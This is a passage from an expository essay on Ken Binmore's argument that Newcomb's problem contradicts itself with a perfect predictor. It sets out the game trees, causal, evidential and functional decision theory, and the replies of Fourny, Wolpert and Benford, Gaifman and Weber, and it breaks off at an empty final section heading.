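# Ken Binmore's objection that Newcomb's problem is ill-posed

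## Newcomb's problem and the claim that it contradicts itself

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. You may take a closed box alone or take it together with a sure sum of money. A predictor has already filled the box only if it forecast that you would take the box alone. The game theorist Ken Binmore argues in *Game Theory* (2007) that the problem's assumptions contradict one another if the predictor is perfect. If so, philosophers cannot use the problem to determine which theory of rational choice is right, although they have tried to since 1969.

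Binmore is a mathematician turned economist and philosopher, and an emeritus professor of economics at University College London. His objection takes up a few pages in chapter 10 of *Game Theory: A Very Short Introduction* (2007), after several arguments about the Prisoner's Dilemma that he considers fallacies. He also devotes section 2.4 of *Rational Decisions*, a book on the foundations of Bayesian decision theory, to Newcomb's problem. That book came out electronically at the end of 2008 and in print in 2009.

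### The story and the two arguments

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick restated it in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), written for Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American. One box holds $1,000. The other holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A being who is very good at predicting choices, perhaps a graduate student from another planet who has measured the state of your brain, has already predicted what you will do. If he expected you to take only the second box, he put the million in it. If he expected you to take both, or to let a random event decide for you, he left it empty. You know all of this, and he knows that you know it.

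Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both of Nozick's boxes were opaque. They make the $1,000 visible, which simplifies the story without changing the problem. The predictor's accuracy matters more for Binmore's objection. Nozick asked only that you have "enormous confidence" in the predictor, who is "almost certainly" right. Binmore's predictor, Bob, is never wrong about the chooser, Alice. Binmore also reduces the prizes to one dollar and two dollars, and he calls one-boxing (taking only the closed box) "dove" and two-boxing (taking both) "hawk".

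In Nozick's version the payoffs are these:

| | Predictor expected one box: $1,000,000 in the closed box | Predictor expected both: closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Comparing the two rows within either column favors taking both boxes. The money is already in the closed box or it is not, and in each case the second row is better by $1,000. Two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever the state of the world, and you can see this without estimating the predictor's skill. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, makes the same point with a friend who has seen inside the closed box and can signal which choice would pay you more. She would signal "both" whether the box were empty or full, so you know her advice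 before she gives it and would know it even if she did not exist.

The argument for one box starts from the predictor's record. Suppose that he is right 90 percent of the time, whichever choice you make, and that you value money in proportion to its amount. Taking one box then gives you a 0.9 chance of $1 million, which is worth $900,000 on average. Taking both gives you a 0.1 chance of $1,001,000 and a 0.9 chance of $1,000, which is worth $101,000. The argument also works with a much less accurate predictor. If *p* is the probability of a correct forecast, one-boxing is worth *p* × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. With Binmore's smaller prizes, the threshold rises to 0.75.

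Of the first 148 letters readers sent to Gardner's column, 89 recommended taking one box and 37 recommended taking both. Professional philosophers tend to prefer both. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which only about 55 percent of respondents took a side, and about 60 percent of those chose both boxes. In a 2020 survey, 39 percent chose both boxes and 31 percent chose one.

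One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up poor if two-boxing is rational. The textbook chapter defends two-boxers with an analogy. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. Likewise, the one-boxers who won $1,000,000 in effect had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum. Arif Ahmed, who edited the 2018 collection, replies that two people have the same opportunities if what they expect to get depends in the same way on what they intend to do. By that measure, one-boxers and two-boxers have the same opportunities. Spencer objects that one could then improve a poor man's opportunities merely by deluding him about his prospects.

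### Three theories of choice

These arguments rest on general theories. Supporters of these theories agree that a rational person maximises expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

In causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects. Anything your act cannot influence has the same probability whichever act you choose, and by the time you choose, you cannot influence the contents of the closed box. If *q* is your probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This holds for every value of *q*, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

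In evidential decision theory (EDT), you ask how probable each outcome is given that you perform the act, so you treat your own act as evidence about the world. Richard Jeffrey worked out the mathematics in 1965. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, and the 0.9 and 0.1 in the calculation above are conditional probabilities of this kind. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. The theory is attractive because it relies on conditional probability, which is a clear notion, rather than on causation, which is disputed. Its critics object that an evidentialist merely seeks good news, when you should try to bring about good outcomes.

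Nozick supported that criticism with a case about an inherited disease. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a disease whose gene also produces a bent for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that he carries the gene, so if he goes by the conditional probabilities he should play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because nothing the son does now can change who his father is. He concluded that dominance can be set aside only if the act influences the state, and that a probabilistic link between them is not enough. But he added that an analogy with a clear case does not by itself settle an obscure one, since whatever makes them differ in clarity may also be a reason to decide them differently.

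Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, belongs to a family of "logical" decision theories. The Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem* gives the family's rule, which is to decide as though you were choosing the output of your decision algorithm. A predictor who has modelled that algorithm will have forecast the same output. You therefore compute what you would get if the algorithm returned "one box" and what you would get if it returned "both boxes", let the forecast vary with the output, and take one box. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the calculation gives the same figures as the evidential one, but for a different reason, which matters in the case of the inherited disease. The gene does not contain a model of the son's reasoning, so FDT, like causal decision theory, gives him no reason to avoid graduate school.

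### What depends on the problem being well-posed

In most everyday choices, an act is evidence for an outcome because it helps to cause it, so evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice. To choose between the theories, philosophers need a case in which an act is evidence for an outcome it does not help to cause. Newcomb's problem is the standard case, and Spencer calls it a "dialectical fulcrum". They ask what a rational person would do in the story and count it against a theory if the theory recommends something else.

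That only works if someone could be in the situation described. Spencer asks what to do on the condition that the set-up is coherent and possible, and Binmore denies that it is when the predictor is perfect. If Binmore is right, the one-boxer and the two-boxer have each reasoned correctly from some of the assumptions and dropped another, so they are not disagreeing about rationality.

Causal and evidential theorists would still disagree without Newcomb's problem, because they have other cases. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* offers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which you care only about your own sentence. You serve five years if you and your partner both confess and one year if you both stay silent. If only one of you confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Say you are 80 percent confident that your partner, who thinks much as you do, will choose as you choose. The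 evidential theorist expects 2.4 years for silence and 4 for confession, and so stays silent. The causal theorist confesses, since that shortens the sentence whatever the partner does. Binmore would not accept this case either, because he argues that players whose choices are correlated are not choosing independently and so are not playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. But like-minded prisoners can certainly exist, whatever one calls their game. It is much less certain that a perfect predictor can exist, and this matters for FDT in particular, because much of its appeal comes from stories about predictors.

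### Unrealistic, underspecified or contradictory

A problem is ill-posed if its stated assumptions cannot all hold, or if they do not determine which problem is to be solved. Critics of Newcomb's problem have made both claims, often mixed with the milder complaint that the story is science fiction. George Fredericks, a physicist who wrote to Gardner's column, thought the predictor was physically impossible because foreseeing your choice would require knowing about every light signal due to reach your eyes, and so gathering information faster than light. Even if Fredericks was right, a physically impossible situation can still be logically possible, and a thought experiment about the norms of choice requires only logical possibility. His objection also applies mainly to near-certain prediction, whereas the expected-value argument requires an accuracy of only about 50.05 percent.

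A more serious worry is that the story leaves out something you would need to know before you could choose. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) use Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, to show that the recommendations to take one box and to take both assume different links between your choice and the prediction. If they are right, people have been arguing about two different problems under one name, and there may be nothing wrong with either.

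The predictor's accuracy is ambiguous too. Isaac Levi observed in 1975, as Schmidtz and Wright report, that "right 90 percent of the time" most naturally describes how often people do what the predictor forecast. The usual calculation needs to know how often, among people who make a given choice, he had forecast that choice. Suppose he forecasts one-boxing for 10 people and two-boxing for 90, and 90 percent of each group do as he expected. Eighteen people then take one box (nine from each group), and only nine of them find the million. The expected value of one-boxing drops from $900,000 to $500,000 with no change in the predictor's overall score, though an evidential theorist would still take one box at those odds.

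Binmore argues that the assumptions cannot all be true together, however one fills in the details. Some of Nozick's first readers raised a similar objection. In 13 of the 148 letters, they called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and in four more they held that the predictor cannot exist because his existence would lead to a contradiction. Those who alleged inconsistency argued that a decision someone can predict is not free, and so is not a choice. Nozick found this hard to sustain, because the being seems to predict choices. He added that a decision can be predictable without being caused. José Luis Bermúdez later argued, in the 2018 collection, that an ideal agent could never face the problem. According to Slezak in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Jeffrey had also stopped regarding it as a genuine decision problem by 2004, and likened it to Escher's staircase, which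 one climbs continuously only to end up where one started.

Binmore claims that there can be no game in which Alice moves after Bob, Bob knows her choice, and Alice has more than one choice. This claim does not depend on a premise about free will. Since anything follows from a contradiction, he writes, Nozick could as well have argued that the problem shows 2 + 2 = 5. This is not quite fair to Nozick, whose predictor was only almost certain to be right. With such a predictor, Nozick defended dominance and took both boxes. He favoured one box only in the limiting case of a predictor who cannot err. Binmore accepts that a consistent game is possible if the predictor can make mistakes. He argues against taking one box in that game on different grounds, that a dominated choice is never the best one.

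## Writing the story as a game: Binmore's three requirements

In Binmore's version in *Game Theory*, the second box always holds one dollar, and the first holds either two dollars or nothing. Alice plays dove by taking only the first box, or hawk by taking both. Bob decides what goes into the first box, and he plays dove by putting in the two dollars or hawk by leaving it empty. He wants to catch Alice out, so he plays whatever he predicts she will play. Since he is never wrong, she gets two dollars if she plays dove and one dollar if she plays hawk. Yet whatever is in the first box, hawk gets her one dollar more than dove would.

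Binmore's three requirements are that Alice moves after Bob, that Bob knows her choice, and that she has more than one choice. He claims that no game meets all three, and he supports this by trying to draw one.

### Two attempts to draw the game

Game theorists draw a game as a tree, called its extensive form. Each branching point belongs to the player who moves there, the branches are that player's possible moves, and the payoffs are at the ends. A strategy is a plan that names a move for every situation the player can tell apart from the others.

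In Binmore's first tree, Alice moves first and Bob sees what she does. Bob's plan must include a reply to dove and a reply to hawk, so he has four plans. Binmore writes each as a pair of letters, with the reply to dove first. The plan *dh*, for example, answers dove with dove and hawk with hawk. He leaves Bob's payoffs open, but the amounts in the boxes settle Alice's:

| Alice-first tree | Bob: *dd* | Bob: *dh* | Bob: *hd* | Bob: *hh* |
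|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays dove | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice plays hawk | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A perfect predictor follows *dh*, against which Alice gets 2 from dove and 1 from hawk. Hawk is better against the other three plans, but it does not dominate dove, because a dominant strategy must do better against every plan. Playing dove makes sense here because Bob will copy whatever Alice does. But this requires Alice to move before Bob, and in the story she moves after him.

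In the other tree, Bob moves first and Alice doesn't see his move. Her two branching points, one after each of Bob's moves, then form a single *information set*, a group of points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. She has to make the same choice at both. Bob has nothing to observe, so his only plans are dove and hawk:

| Bob-first tree | Bob: dove | Bob: hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays dove | 2 | 0 |
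| Alice plays hawk | 3 | 1 |

Now hawk does dominate. But Bob fills the box or leaves it empty before Alice has done anything, and he has no plan that copies her move, so in Binmore's view he doesn't know her choice. Removing one of Alice's branches could give him that knowledge. If hawk is her only move, Bob knows she will play it, but then she has no choice to make.

So the one-boxer takes the figures 2 and 1 from the Alice-first tree, and the two-boxer takes the dominance argument from the Bob-first tree. Binmore sees no paradox in Alice playing differently in different games.

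Binmore returned to the problem in *Rational Decisions*, in a section of about a page just before he introduces the extensive form. The section is a minor part of the book. Igami (2012), reviewing the book in Japanese, summarises the chapter without mentioning Newcomb and spends most of the review on Binmore's attack on the belief that Bayes's theorem can handle every decision.

### The twins

A few pages before he reaches Newcomb, Binmore makes the same complaint about an argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the argument, two rational people who face the same problem will choose the same action, so Alice and Bob will both play dove or both play hawk. Alice prefers that they both play dove, so she should play dove. Binmore calls this the fallacy of the twins, "a correct analysis of the wrong game". He says the reasoning would be correct if Alice and Bob were genetically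 identical and the question were which inherited behaviour best promotes biological fitness. But that would be a game with one player, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has two, who choose independently.

The resemblance to Newcomb's problem is close. In the Bob-first tree, Alice ranks hawk against dove first, then dove against dove, hawk against hawk, and dove against hawk. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranks the outcomes in the same order. From Alice's side, the two games differ only in what Bob wants.

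That difference weakens the comparison, however. Binmore's quickest argument against the twins is that Bob is rational and one of his two moves is irrational, so he wouldn't copy Alice if she made that move. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because Bob has his own reasons for playing hawk. In Newcomb's problem he wants only to match Alice, so neither move is irrational in itself. But Binmore's point about independence still applies. You can't treat Bob's move as a separate choice and also let it change whenever Alice's does.

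Binmore's example of the "wasted vote" shows this more clearly than the twins do. He imagines a very close election with a million voters, 5 percent of them undecided, in which Alice's vote would settle the result once in 8,000 years. Pundits tell her to count the votes of everyone who thinks as she does, perhaps 10,000 people, since a block of that size could easily be decisive. Binmore replies that these people will not change their minds about voting if Alice stays at home and watches television. He may well grant that they usually do what she does, but his point is about what they would do if she did something else.

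### Being right, and being right whatever she does

The same distinction causes trouble for Binmore's own argument. Suppose that in the Bob-first tree, Bob gets a payoff of one for a correct forecast and nothing for a mistake. Hawk dominates, so a rational Alice plays hawk. Bob knows that she is rational, so he leaves the box empty. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Bob has moved first. He believed, for good reasons, that Alice would play hawk, and she did, which is enough for knowledge on most accounts. Alice could have played dove, though she would have got nothing. All three requirements therefore seem to hold in the tree that Binmore offers as a failure.

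This Bob's forecast is right, but it would not have been right for every choice Alice could have made. If she had played dove, the box would still have been empty and his forecast would have been wrong.

Binmore's contradiction needs the stronger condition, that Bob would be right whatever Alice did. Under that condition, only two plays of the game are possible, one where both play dove and one where both play hawk. But in the tree where Bob moves first, either of Alice's moves can follow either of Bob's, so Bob could play dove and Alice hawk, and Bob would then be wrong. Binmore is right that the condition is inconsistent with this tree. But the condition doesn't follow merely from Bob's knowing Alice's choice. Necessarily, if Bob knows that Alice will play hawk, she will play hawk, but it doesn't follow that she has to.

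An infallible predictor cannot make mistakes, which is a stronger condition than being inerrant, or simply making none. Most people who tell the story leave the stronger condition out. *Contingent free choice* (Fourny 2019) gives the predictor a record of a thousand correct forecasts in a thousand games, in which some players took one box and others took both. *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (Maitzen and Wilson 2003) starts from a version by Richmond Campbell in which the predictor is "almost 100 per cent reliable" and you are practically certain that he will be right this time. Both descriptions cover how forecasts have turned out or will turn out, but not what the predictor would have forecast if a player had chosen differently. Binmore's Bob, who is "always able" to predict Alice perfectly, sounds infallible, but a predictor with a flawless record may be only inerrant.

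Binmore has a good answer, which is that the one-boxer's argument for dove compares payoffs that go with different forecasts. Alice gets 2 only if Bob predicted dove, and 1 only if he predicted hawk. If Bob is merely right about what she in fact does, and she in fact plays hawk, then dove would have brought her nothing. On this reading the story is consistent, but the one-boxer can no longer say that Alice would have done better by playing dove. To say that, he has to credit Bob with the plan *dh*, which is available only to someone who moves second. So Binmore can argue that hawk is plainly right if the story is consistent, and that the story is puzzling only if it contradicts itself.

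This works against one-boxers who argue from what would have happened, but not against evidential decision theorists, who ask only how probable each forecast is given each choice. If there are many Alices, half of whom play dove and half hawk, and Bob forecasts every one correctly, the probability of a correct forecast is 1 given either choice, and the example contains no contradiction. Binmore would object that Alice should not use those probabilities to decide. He may be correct, but that is an objection to a theory of choice, and he had set out to show that there is no well-posed problem on which such theories could differ.

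### Two meanings of "could have chosen otherwise"

The requirement that Alice has more than one choice can also be read in two ways. Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who is mainly interested in the foundations of quantum theory, defines both. Under *independent free choice*, anything Alice's decision could not have caused is uncorrelated with that decision and would have been the same whichever option she took. Under *contingent free choice*, she need only have been able to act otherwise, meaning that for each option there is some possible world in which she takes it, though the past in that world may differ from the actual past.

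He explains the difference using David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the closest possible world where A holds. If Alice takes one box, as predicted, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about the closest world in which she takes both. A two-boxer thinks the past is the same there, so the million is in the box and the forecast is wrong, while a one-boxer thinks the forecast is right there too, so the box is empty. Under independent free choice, Alice can falsify any forecast by doing something else, but under contingent free choice, one can add without contradiction that the forecast is correct in every possible world.

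Whether Binmore's three requirements are consistent depends on what it means for Alice to have more than one choice. Suppose the only possible plays are the two in which Bob's prediction matches Alice's choice. Bob moves first and is right in both, and each of Alice's options occurs in one of them. If having more than one choice means contingent free choice, all three requirements are met, even though Bob could not have been wrong. But they contradict one another if it means independent free choice. Ordinary game theory assumes the independent kind, as Fourny agrees, because a player looking for a best reply considers changing her own strategy while everyone else's stays the same. Binmore is therefore right that no game in the usual sense fits the story.

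There may be other senses. Fourny and his colleagues have a solution for games in which the players predict each other correctly in every possible world. Fourny's example is a baker, Peter, who can give Mary a loaf before she decides whether to pay. If he keeps the loaf, both get 0. If he hands it over and she pays, both get 1. If he hands it over and she doesn't pay, he gets −1 and she gets 2. By the usual reasoning, Mary would not pay, so Peter keeps the loaf. With perfect prediction, Mary cannot take the bread for nothing, because Peter would have foreseen it and kept the loaf. Payment is then the only outcome that can follow if he hands it over, so he does, and she pays. Fourny and his colleagues proved that every game in which players see all earlier moves and no payoffs are tied has exactly one solution of this kind, and that no other outcome is better for everyone.

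Binmore would probably not accept this as a theory of rational play. Mary has the loaf in her hand and would gain by walking off. Fourny explains that if she were going to walk off, she would never have been given the choice. For readers who find that too strong, he suggests that Mary could be following something like Kant's categorical imperative. But Binmore puts the categorical imperative first on his list of fallacies about the Prisoner's Dilemma and considers it wishful thinking.

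Contingent free choice also requires a more reliable predictor than the usual story provides. Fourny reports that Lewis thought two worlds are closer the more of space and time they share. By that standard, if a world with the same past and a mistaken forecast is possible, it is the closest world in which Alice takes both boxes. The one-boxer has to rule out such a world altogether, and a thousand correct forecasts can't do that because they show only that the predictor has not yet made a mistake.

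### A regress and a pair of Bayes nets

Maitzen and Wilson argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, however reliable or unreliable the predictor. To face the problem, you must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take. They ask which circumstances this forecast is about. It can't be about circumstances where you lack that belief, since you would then have no reason to leave the sure $1,000 behind. So he must have forecast how many boxes you will take when you believe that he has forecast how many boxes you will take. The same question arises about the forecast mentioned at the end of that sentence, and each answer raises it again. The only way to stop the regress, they argue, is to let "how many boxes you will take" mean "two", which makes two-boxing trivially correct.

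This argument is much weaker than Binmore's. The regress starts only if a description of your choice has to include what you believe when you make it, and it doesn't have to. "The number of boxes you take at noon tomorrow" is short, does not mean "two", and refers to something a predictor could forecast. Similarly, pollsters forecast elections in which the voters have read the polls, and people understand what they are forecasting. Burgess's *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* also sets out to defend the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, among others.

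Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They assume that a rational player cooperates only if she believes that the other will. In a note, they defend this assumption by pointing out that it is automatically true if no rational player ever cooperates. But in that case everybody defects whatever they believe, so nobody's payoff depends on an endless chain of beliefs. They add that a game with so trivial an answer hardly deserves to be called a dilemma. Binmore would see no defect in this triviality. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he calls the analysis of the game trivial and asks why some scholars feel such a need to deny the obvious.

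Wolpert and Benford come much closer to his argument. Let *y* be your choice and *g* the predictor's guess. The joint probability of the two can be split up in two ways:

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

Both are correct for any pair of variables. The dispute is over who sets which factor. A player they call Fearful thinks the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), the probability of each guess given each choice, and you set P(*y*). If the predictor makes the guess match the choice every time, you should take one box and collect the million. Realist thinks you set P(*y* | *g*), which has to be the same for every guess because you don't know the guess, and the predictor sets P(*g*). You should then take both boxes, whatever P(*g*) is. Wolpert and Benford note that in an ordinary game with Fearful's structure, you would choose first and the predictor would observe your choice,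 while Realist's structure fits a game with a single stage. These two games are in effect Binmore's two trees.

Wolpert and Benford prove that you and the predictor cannot both have the control that Fearful and Realist describe. Suppose you decide to take both boxes with a probability of three quarters, whatever the guess. The guess then cannot match your choice every time, so the predictor no longer controls his accuracy. The conflict remains if he is right with a lower probability α, as long as α is more than one half. He guesses "one box" with probability α if you take one box and 1 − α if you take both. Since these probabilities differ, his guess and your choice are correlated, unless you are certain to choose a particular option. Wolpert and Benford therefore call perfect accuracy a red herring, whereas Binmore says the contradiction arises only if the predictor never errs.

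But Fearful and Realist are not the only possibilities. In Nozick's story, the being may have measured the state of your brain, and that state could lead to both his forecast and your choice. The forecast and the choice would then be correlated, although neither influenced the other. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could accept this account of the prediction and still disagree about what to do, because they would disagree about whether the probability that the box is full should be conditional on your choice.

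## Writing the story as a Savage decision problem, with a fallible predictor

Economists usually model choice under uncertainty with a framework developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, which Binmore sets out in the first chapter of *Rational Decisions*. In Savage's framework, the dispute over whether the probability of a full box should be conditional on your choice becomes a dispute about what may count as a state of the world.

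### Actions, states and consequences

Binmore's decision-maker, Pandora, has a set A of available actions. The world may be in any of a set B of states, and C is the set of possible consequences. A decision problem is a function

D : A × B → C

which assigns a consequence to every pairing of an action with a state. If Pandora steps into the road, for example, what happens to her depends on whether a car is passing. Each action therefore amounts to a list of consequences, one per state. If the states in Newcomb's problem are "box full" and "box empty", then with Binmore's prizes dove is the list (2, 0) and hawk is the list (3, 1).

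Pandora also has beliefs about which state is likely and preferences among the consequences. Binmore says that her beliefs, her preferences and her judgment of what is feasible should all be independent of each other. He calls this *Aesop's principle*, after the fox who could not reach some grapes and so decided that they must be sour. The fox let what he could do affect what he believed. He would also have broken the principle if he had decided that chickens must be available because they taste better than grapes. Pandora breaks it if she predicts rain because she has lost her umbrella.

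To apply the principle completely, she needs a model in which only D links A, B and C, which can be hard to find. In Binmore's example, Pandora's actions are predictions of the weather. She mustn't take the states to be "correct" and "mistaken", because the true state would then depend on her action. If it is going to rain, predicting rain would make the state "correct" and predicting sun would make it "mistaken". She could use rain and sun as the states instead.

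### Two tables for one story

Applying the weather example to Newcomb's problem is an inference, but a short one. Suppose Alice takes the states to be "Bob is right" and "Bob is wrong":

| | Bob is right | Bob is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays dove | 2 | 0 |
| Alice plays hawk | 1 | 3 |

Neither action dominates. If Alice thinks Bob is right with probability 0.9, dove is worth 1.8 and hawk 1.2, so she should take one box. But "Bob is right" and "Bob is wrong" fail as states in the same way as the forecaster's. If the box is full, Alice makes Bob right by playing dove and wrong by playing hawk. If the states are instead "box full" and "box empty", her action doesn't affect the state, and hawk dominates.

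Aesop's principle therefore seems to favour two boxes, but only if "independent" means causally independent. Suppose Bob is right about 90 percent of the people who play dove and 90 percent of those who play hawk. The box is then full with probability 0.9 given dove and 0.1 given hawk, so its contents are not probabilistically independent of the choice, even though the choice has no causal effect on them. Bob is right with probability 0.9 either way, so whether he is right is probabilistically independent of the choice, but the choice does affect it causally.

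Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the 2018 collection, assumes states that are causally independent of the act and writes both theories in terms of them. If V(S & A) is the value of doing A in state S, the two theories tell you to maximise these sums over the states:

EDT: Σ Pr(S | A) × V(S & A)

CDT: Σ Pr(S) × V(S & A)

In Savage's framework, Pandora's beliefs about the states don't vary with her action, so choosing "full" and "empty" as the states commits her to the causal formula. A two-boxer who cites the framework against an evidential theorist is therefore assuming the point in dispute.

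Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory needs no such restriction on states. Its probabilities are conditional on the act, so any list of states will do as long as exactly one of them must be true. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses one of Jeffrey's axioms to show that an act's evidential expected utility equals its utility, and this freedom in choosing states follows from the same axiom. With a 90 percent predictor, dove has an expected utility of 1.8 and hawk 1.2 in either table.

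Binmore's own remarks suggest that a violation of Aesop's principle shows a limit of Savage's theory rather than a flaw in the problem. He writes that if a theory is to be uncontroversial, you can't use it to model everything you might like to. He allows that someone could construct a rational decision theory for problems that break the principle, and names Jeffrey's, in which your own choice may be evidence about the choices of others. He is "hesitant" about such theories because he doesn't know how to evaluate their basic assumptions, but that doesn't show a contradiction in the problem.

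Binmore also thinks people making decisions in "large worlds", such as high finance, cannot separate their preferences from their beliefs. He looks for an extension of the theory that would cover their decisions, rather than concluding that those decisions are ill-posed. It is hard to see why Newcomb's problem should get harsher treatment.

D must assign a consequence to every pair, including dove with an empty box and hawk with a full one. If Bob is infallible, neither of those pairs can occur, so the dominance argument compares a possible outcome with an impossible one in each column. This is Binmore's contradiction in Savage's terms. It disappears if Bob can make a mistake, because all four pairs are then possible.

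### Probabilities for one's own choice

Some philosophers object to evidential reasoning because they think you shouldn't forecast a choice you are still making. Isaac Levi held that you cannot know what you will choose while you deliberate, because knowing it would end the deliberation. Wolfgang Spohn held that you should not assign any probabilities to your present options. Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) derives both claims from the more general principle that your reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option but not to your choosing it, unless you mean the choice as a signal to someone else.

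Gaifman illustrates the principle with Eve, whose friend Clive wants to borrow $1,000. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting what people do, warns Eve that Clive is unlikely to repay, and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. If Eve heeds the warning and refuses, she makes Cassandra's prediction about her false. That damages Cassandra's record, perhaps enough that Eve should have ignored the warning. If Eve lends the money, Cassandra's record improves, and Eve should have heeded the warning. Gaifman's solution is for Eve to leave the prediction of her own choice out of her deliberation.

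In Newcomb's problem, it is hard to avoid forecasting your own choice. Let *x* be your probability of taking one box, and let the predictor be right 90 percent of the time, whichever choice you make. The probability that the box is full is then 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), or 0.1 + 0.8*x*. If you think the box is full with probability 0.7, your probability of taking only that box must be 0.75. An evidential theorist can still do her calculation without a value for *x*, because she uses only conditional probabilities, and a causal theorist can rely on dominance. A ban on forecasting your own choice therefore doesn't favor either theory.

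Gaifman's principle has a stronger consequence, that your choice must be probabilistically independent of everything it has no bearing on. If your choice has no bearing on the contents of the box, the evidential argument for taking one box is circular. Gaifman still takes one box, because he thinks that after watching many rounds in which one-boxers get rich, Eve cannot say that her choice has no bearing on what she will find, even though the relevant event is in the past. The principle requires independence but does not settle what is independent of what, and Aesop's principle had the same problem.

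Another of Gaifman's puzzles bears more directly on whether the story is contradictory. Mr. Z. offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam may take the left one or both, and Mr. Z. promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. If Adam takes one box to get the bonus, he is acting rationally and won't get it. Some people told Gaifman that the game was inconsistent. He replied that the promise is "not contradictory but inert". Once Adam has chosen, we can tell whether he earned the bonus, but he can't use the promise as a reason for his choice, so he should ignore it and take the $20. Likewise, a forecast of Alice's choice might be true but useless to her in choosing, without making the story contradictory.

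### Letting the predictor make mistakes

In *Game Theory*, Binmore builds his consistent game with a fallible Bob from the tree in which Bob moves first. He adds chance moves that sometimes remove Alice's opportunity to choose differently from Bob. He gives no numbers, but suppose that chance makes her match Bob 90 percent of the time. Her average payoffs are:

| | Bob played dove | Bob played hawk |
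|---|---|---|
| Alice plans dove | 2 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Alice plans hawk | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 | 1 |

Hawk beats dove by 0.1 whatever Bob did. The margin shrinks as chance intervenes more often, but it reaches zero only when Alice is never free to choose.

This supports Binmore's appeal to dominance, but an evidential theorist could accept all of it. Alice controls only her plan, and nothing in this game connects her plan with Bob's move. Bob predicts well because chance makes Alice copy him, and he may know nothing about her. Planning dove is therefore no evidence that the box is full, so an evidential theorist would also plan hawk. Binmore's game is consistent and has a fallible predictor, but evidential and causal decision theory agree on what Alice should plan.

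If Bob can forecast what Alice will do when she is free, evidential and causal theorists disagree. With Binmore's prizes, an evidential theorist plays dove once Bob's accuracy exceeds 0.75, while a causal theorist who is sure that Bob has already moved plays hawk however accurate Bob is.

Weber (2016) also derives a threshold, but without treating the choice as evidence. His agent is unsure about the order of moves. The being fills the box or leaves it empty before she chooses, but she believes that with probability *p* it will see her choice and can still change the contents. With Binmore's prizes, if the being sees her choice, she gets 2 from dove and 1 from hawk. If it doesn't, hawk gets her 1 more than dove, whatever is in the box. So she should play dove if *p* is above one half. In general, the threshold is the sure sum divided by the prize, or only one in a thousand with Nozick's sums.

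Binmore could fairly object that it is no longer certain that Alice moves after Bob. But the game is consistent, and it satisfies Aesop's principle if the states specify whether the being will see her choice and what it put in the box beforehand. A causal theorist can take one box in this game, because she thinks her choice may affect the contents.

Weber's being also predicts perfectly in equilibrium, whether *p* is high or low. It knows the agent's *p*, works out what she will do and fills the box accordingly. Two agents could therefore face a being that makes no mistakes, yet one should take one box and the other should take both.

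Agents who like risk are an exception. Suppose Alice's utility is the square of the money she gets, and *p* is 0.5. If she thinks the being has left the box empty, dove is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 and hawk is worth 1, so she plays dove. If she thinks it has filled the box, dove is worth 4 and hawk is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5, so she plays hawk. Either way, her taste for risk makes the being's initial forecast wrong, even though the rules contain no contradiction. Weber finds that the being can then achieve a perfect record only by threatening to withhold the prize even when it sees her take one box, a threat it would have no reason to carry out.

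Weber's threshold is closely related to the evidential one. A being that sees Alice's choice 80 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin is right 90 percent of the time, which makes dove worth 1.8 to her and hawk 1.2. The evidential theorist gets the same figures for a 90 percent predictor, but here the causal theorist accepts them too. If the being were right equally often because it had studied Alice beforehand, the causal theorist would take both boxes. What Alice should do therefore depends on how the predictor achieves its accuracy, as well as on how accurate it is.

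### Two ways to build a predictor

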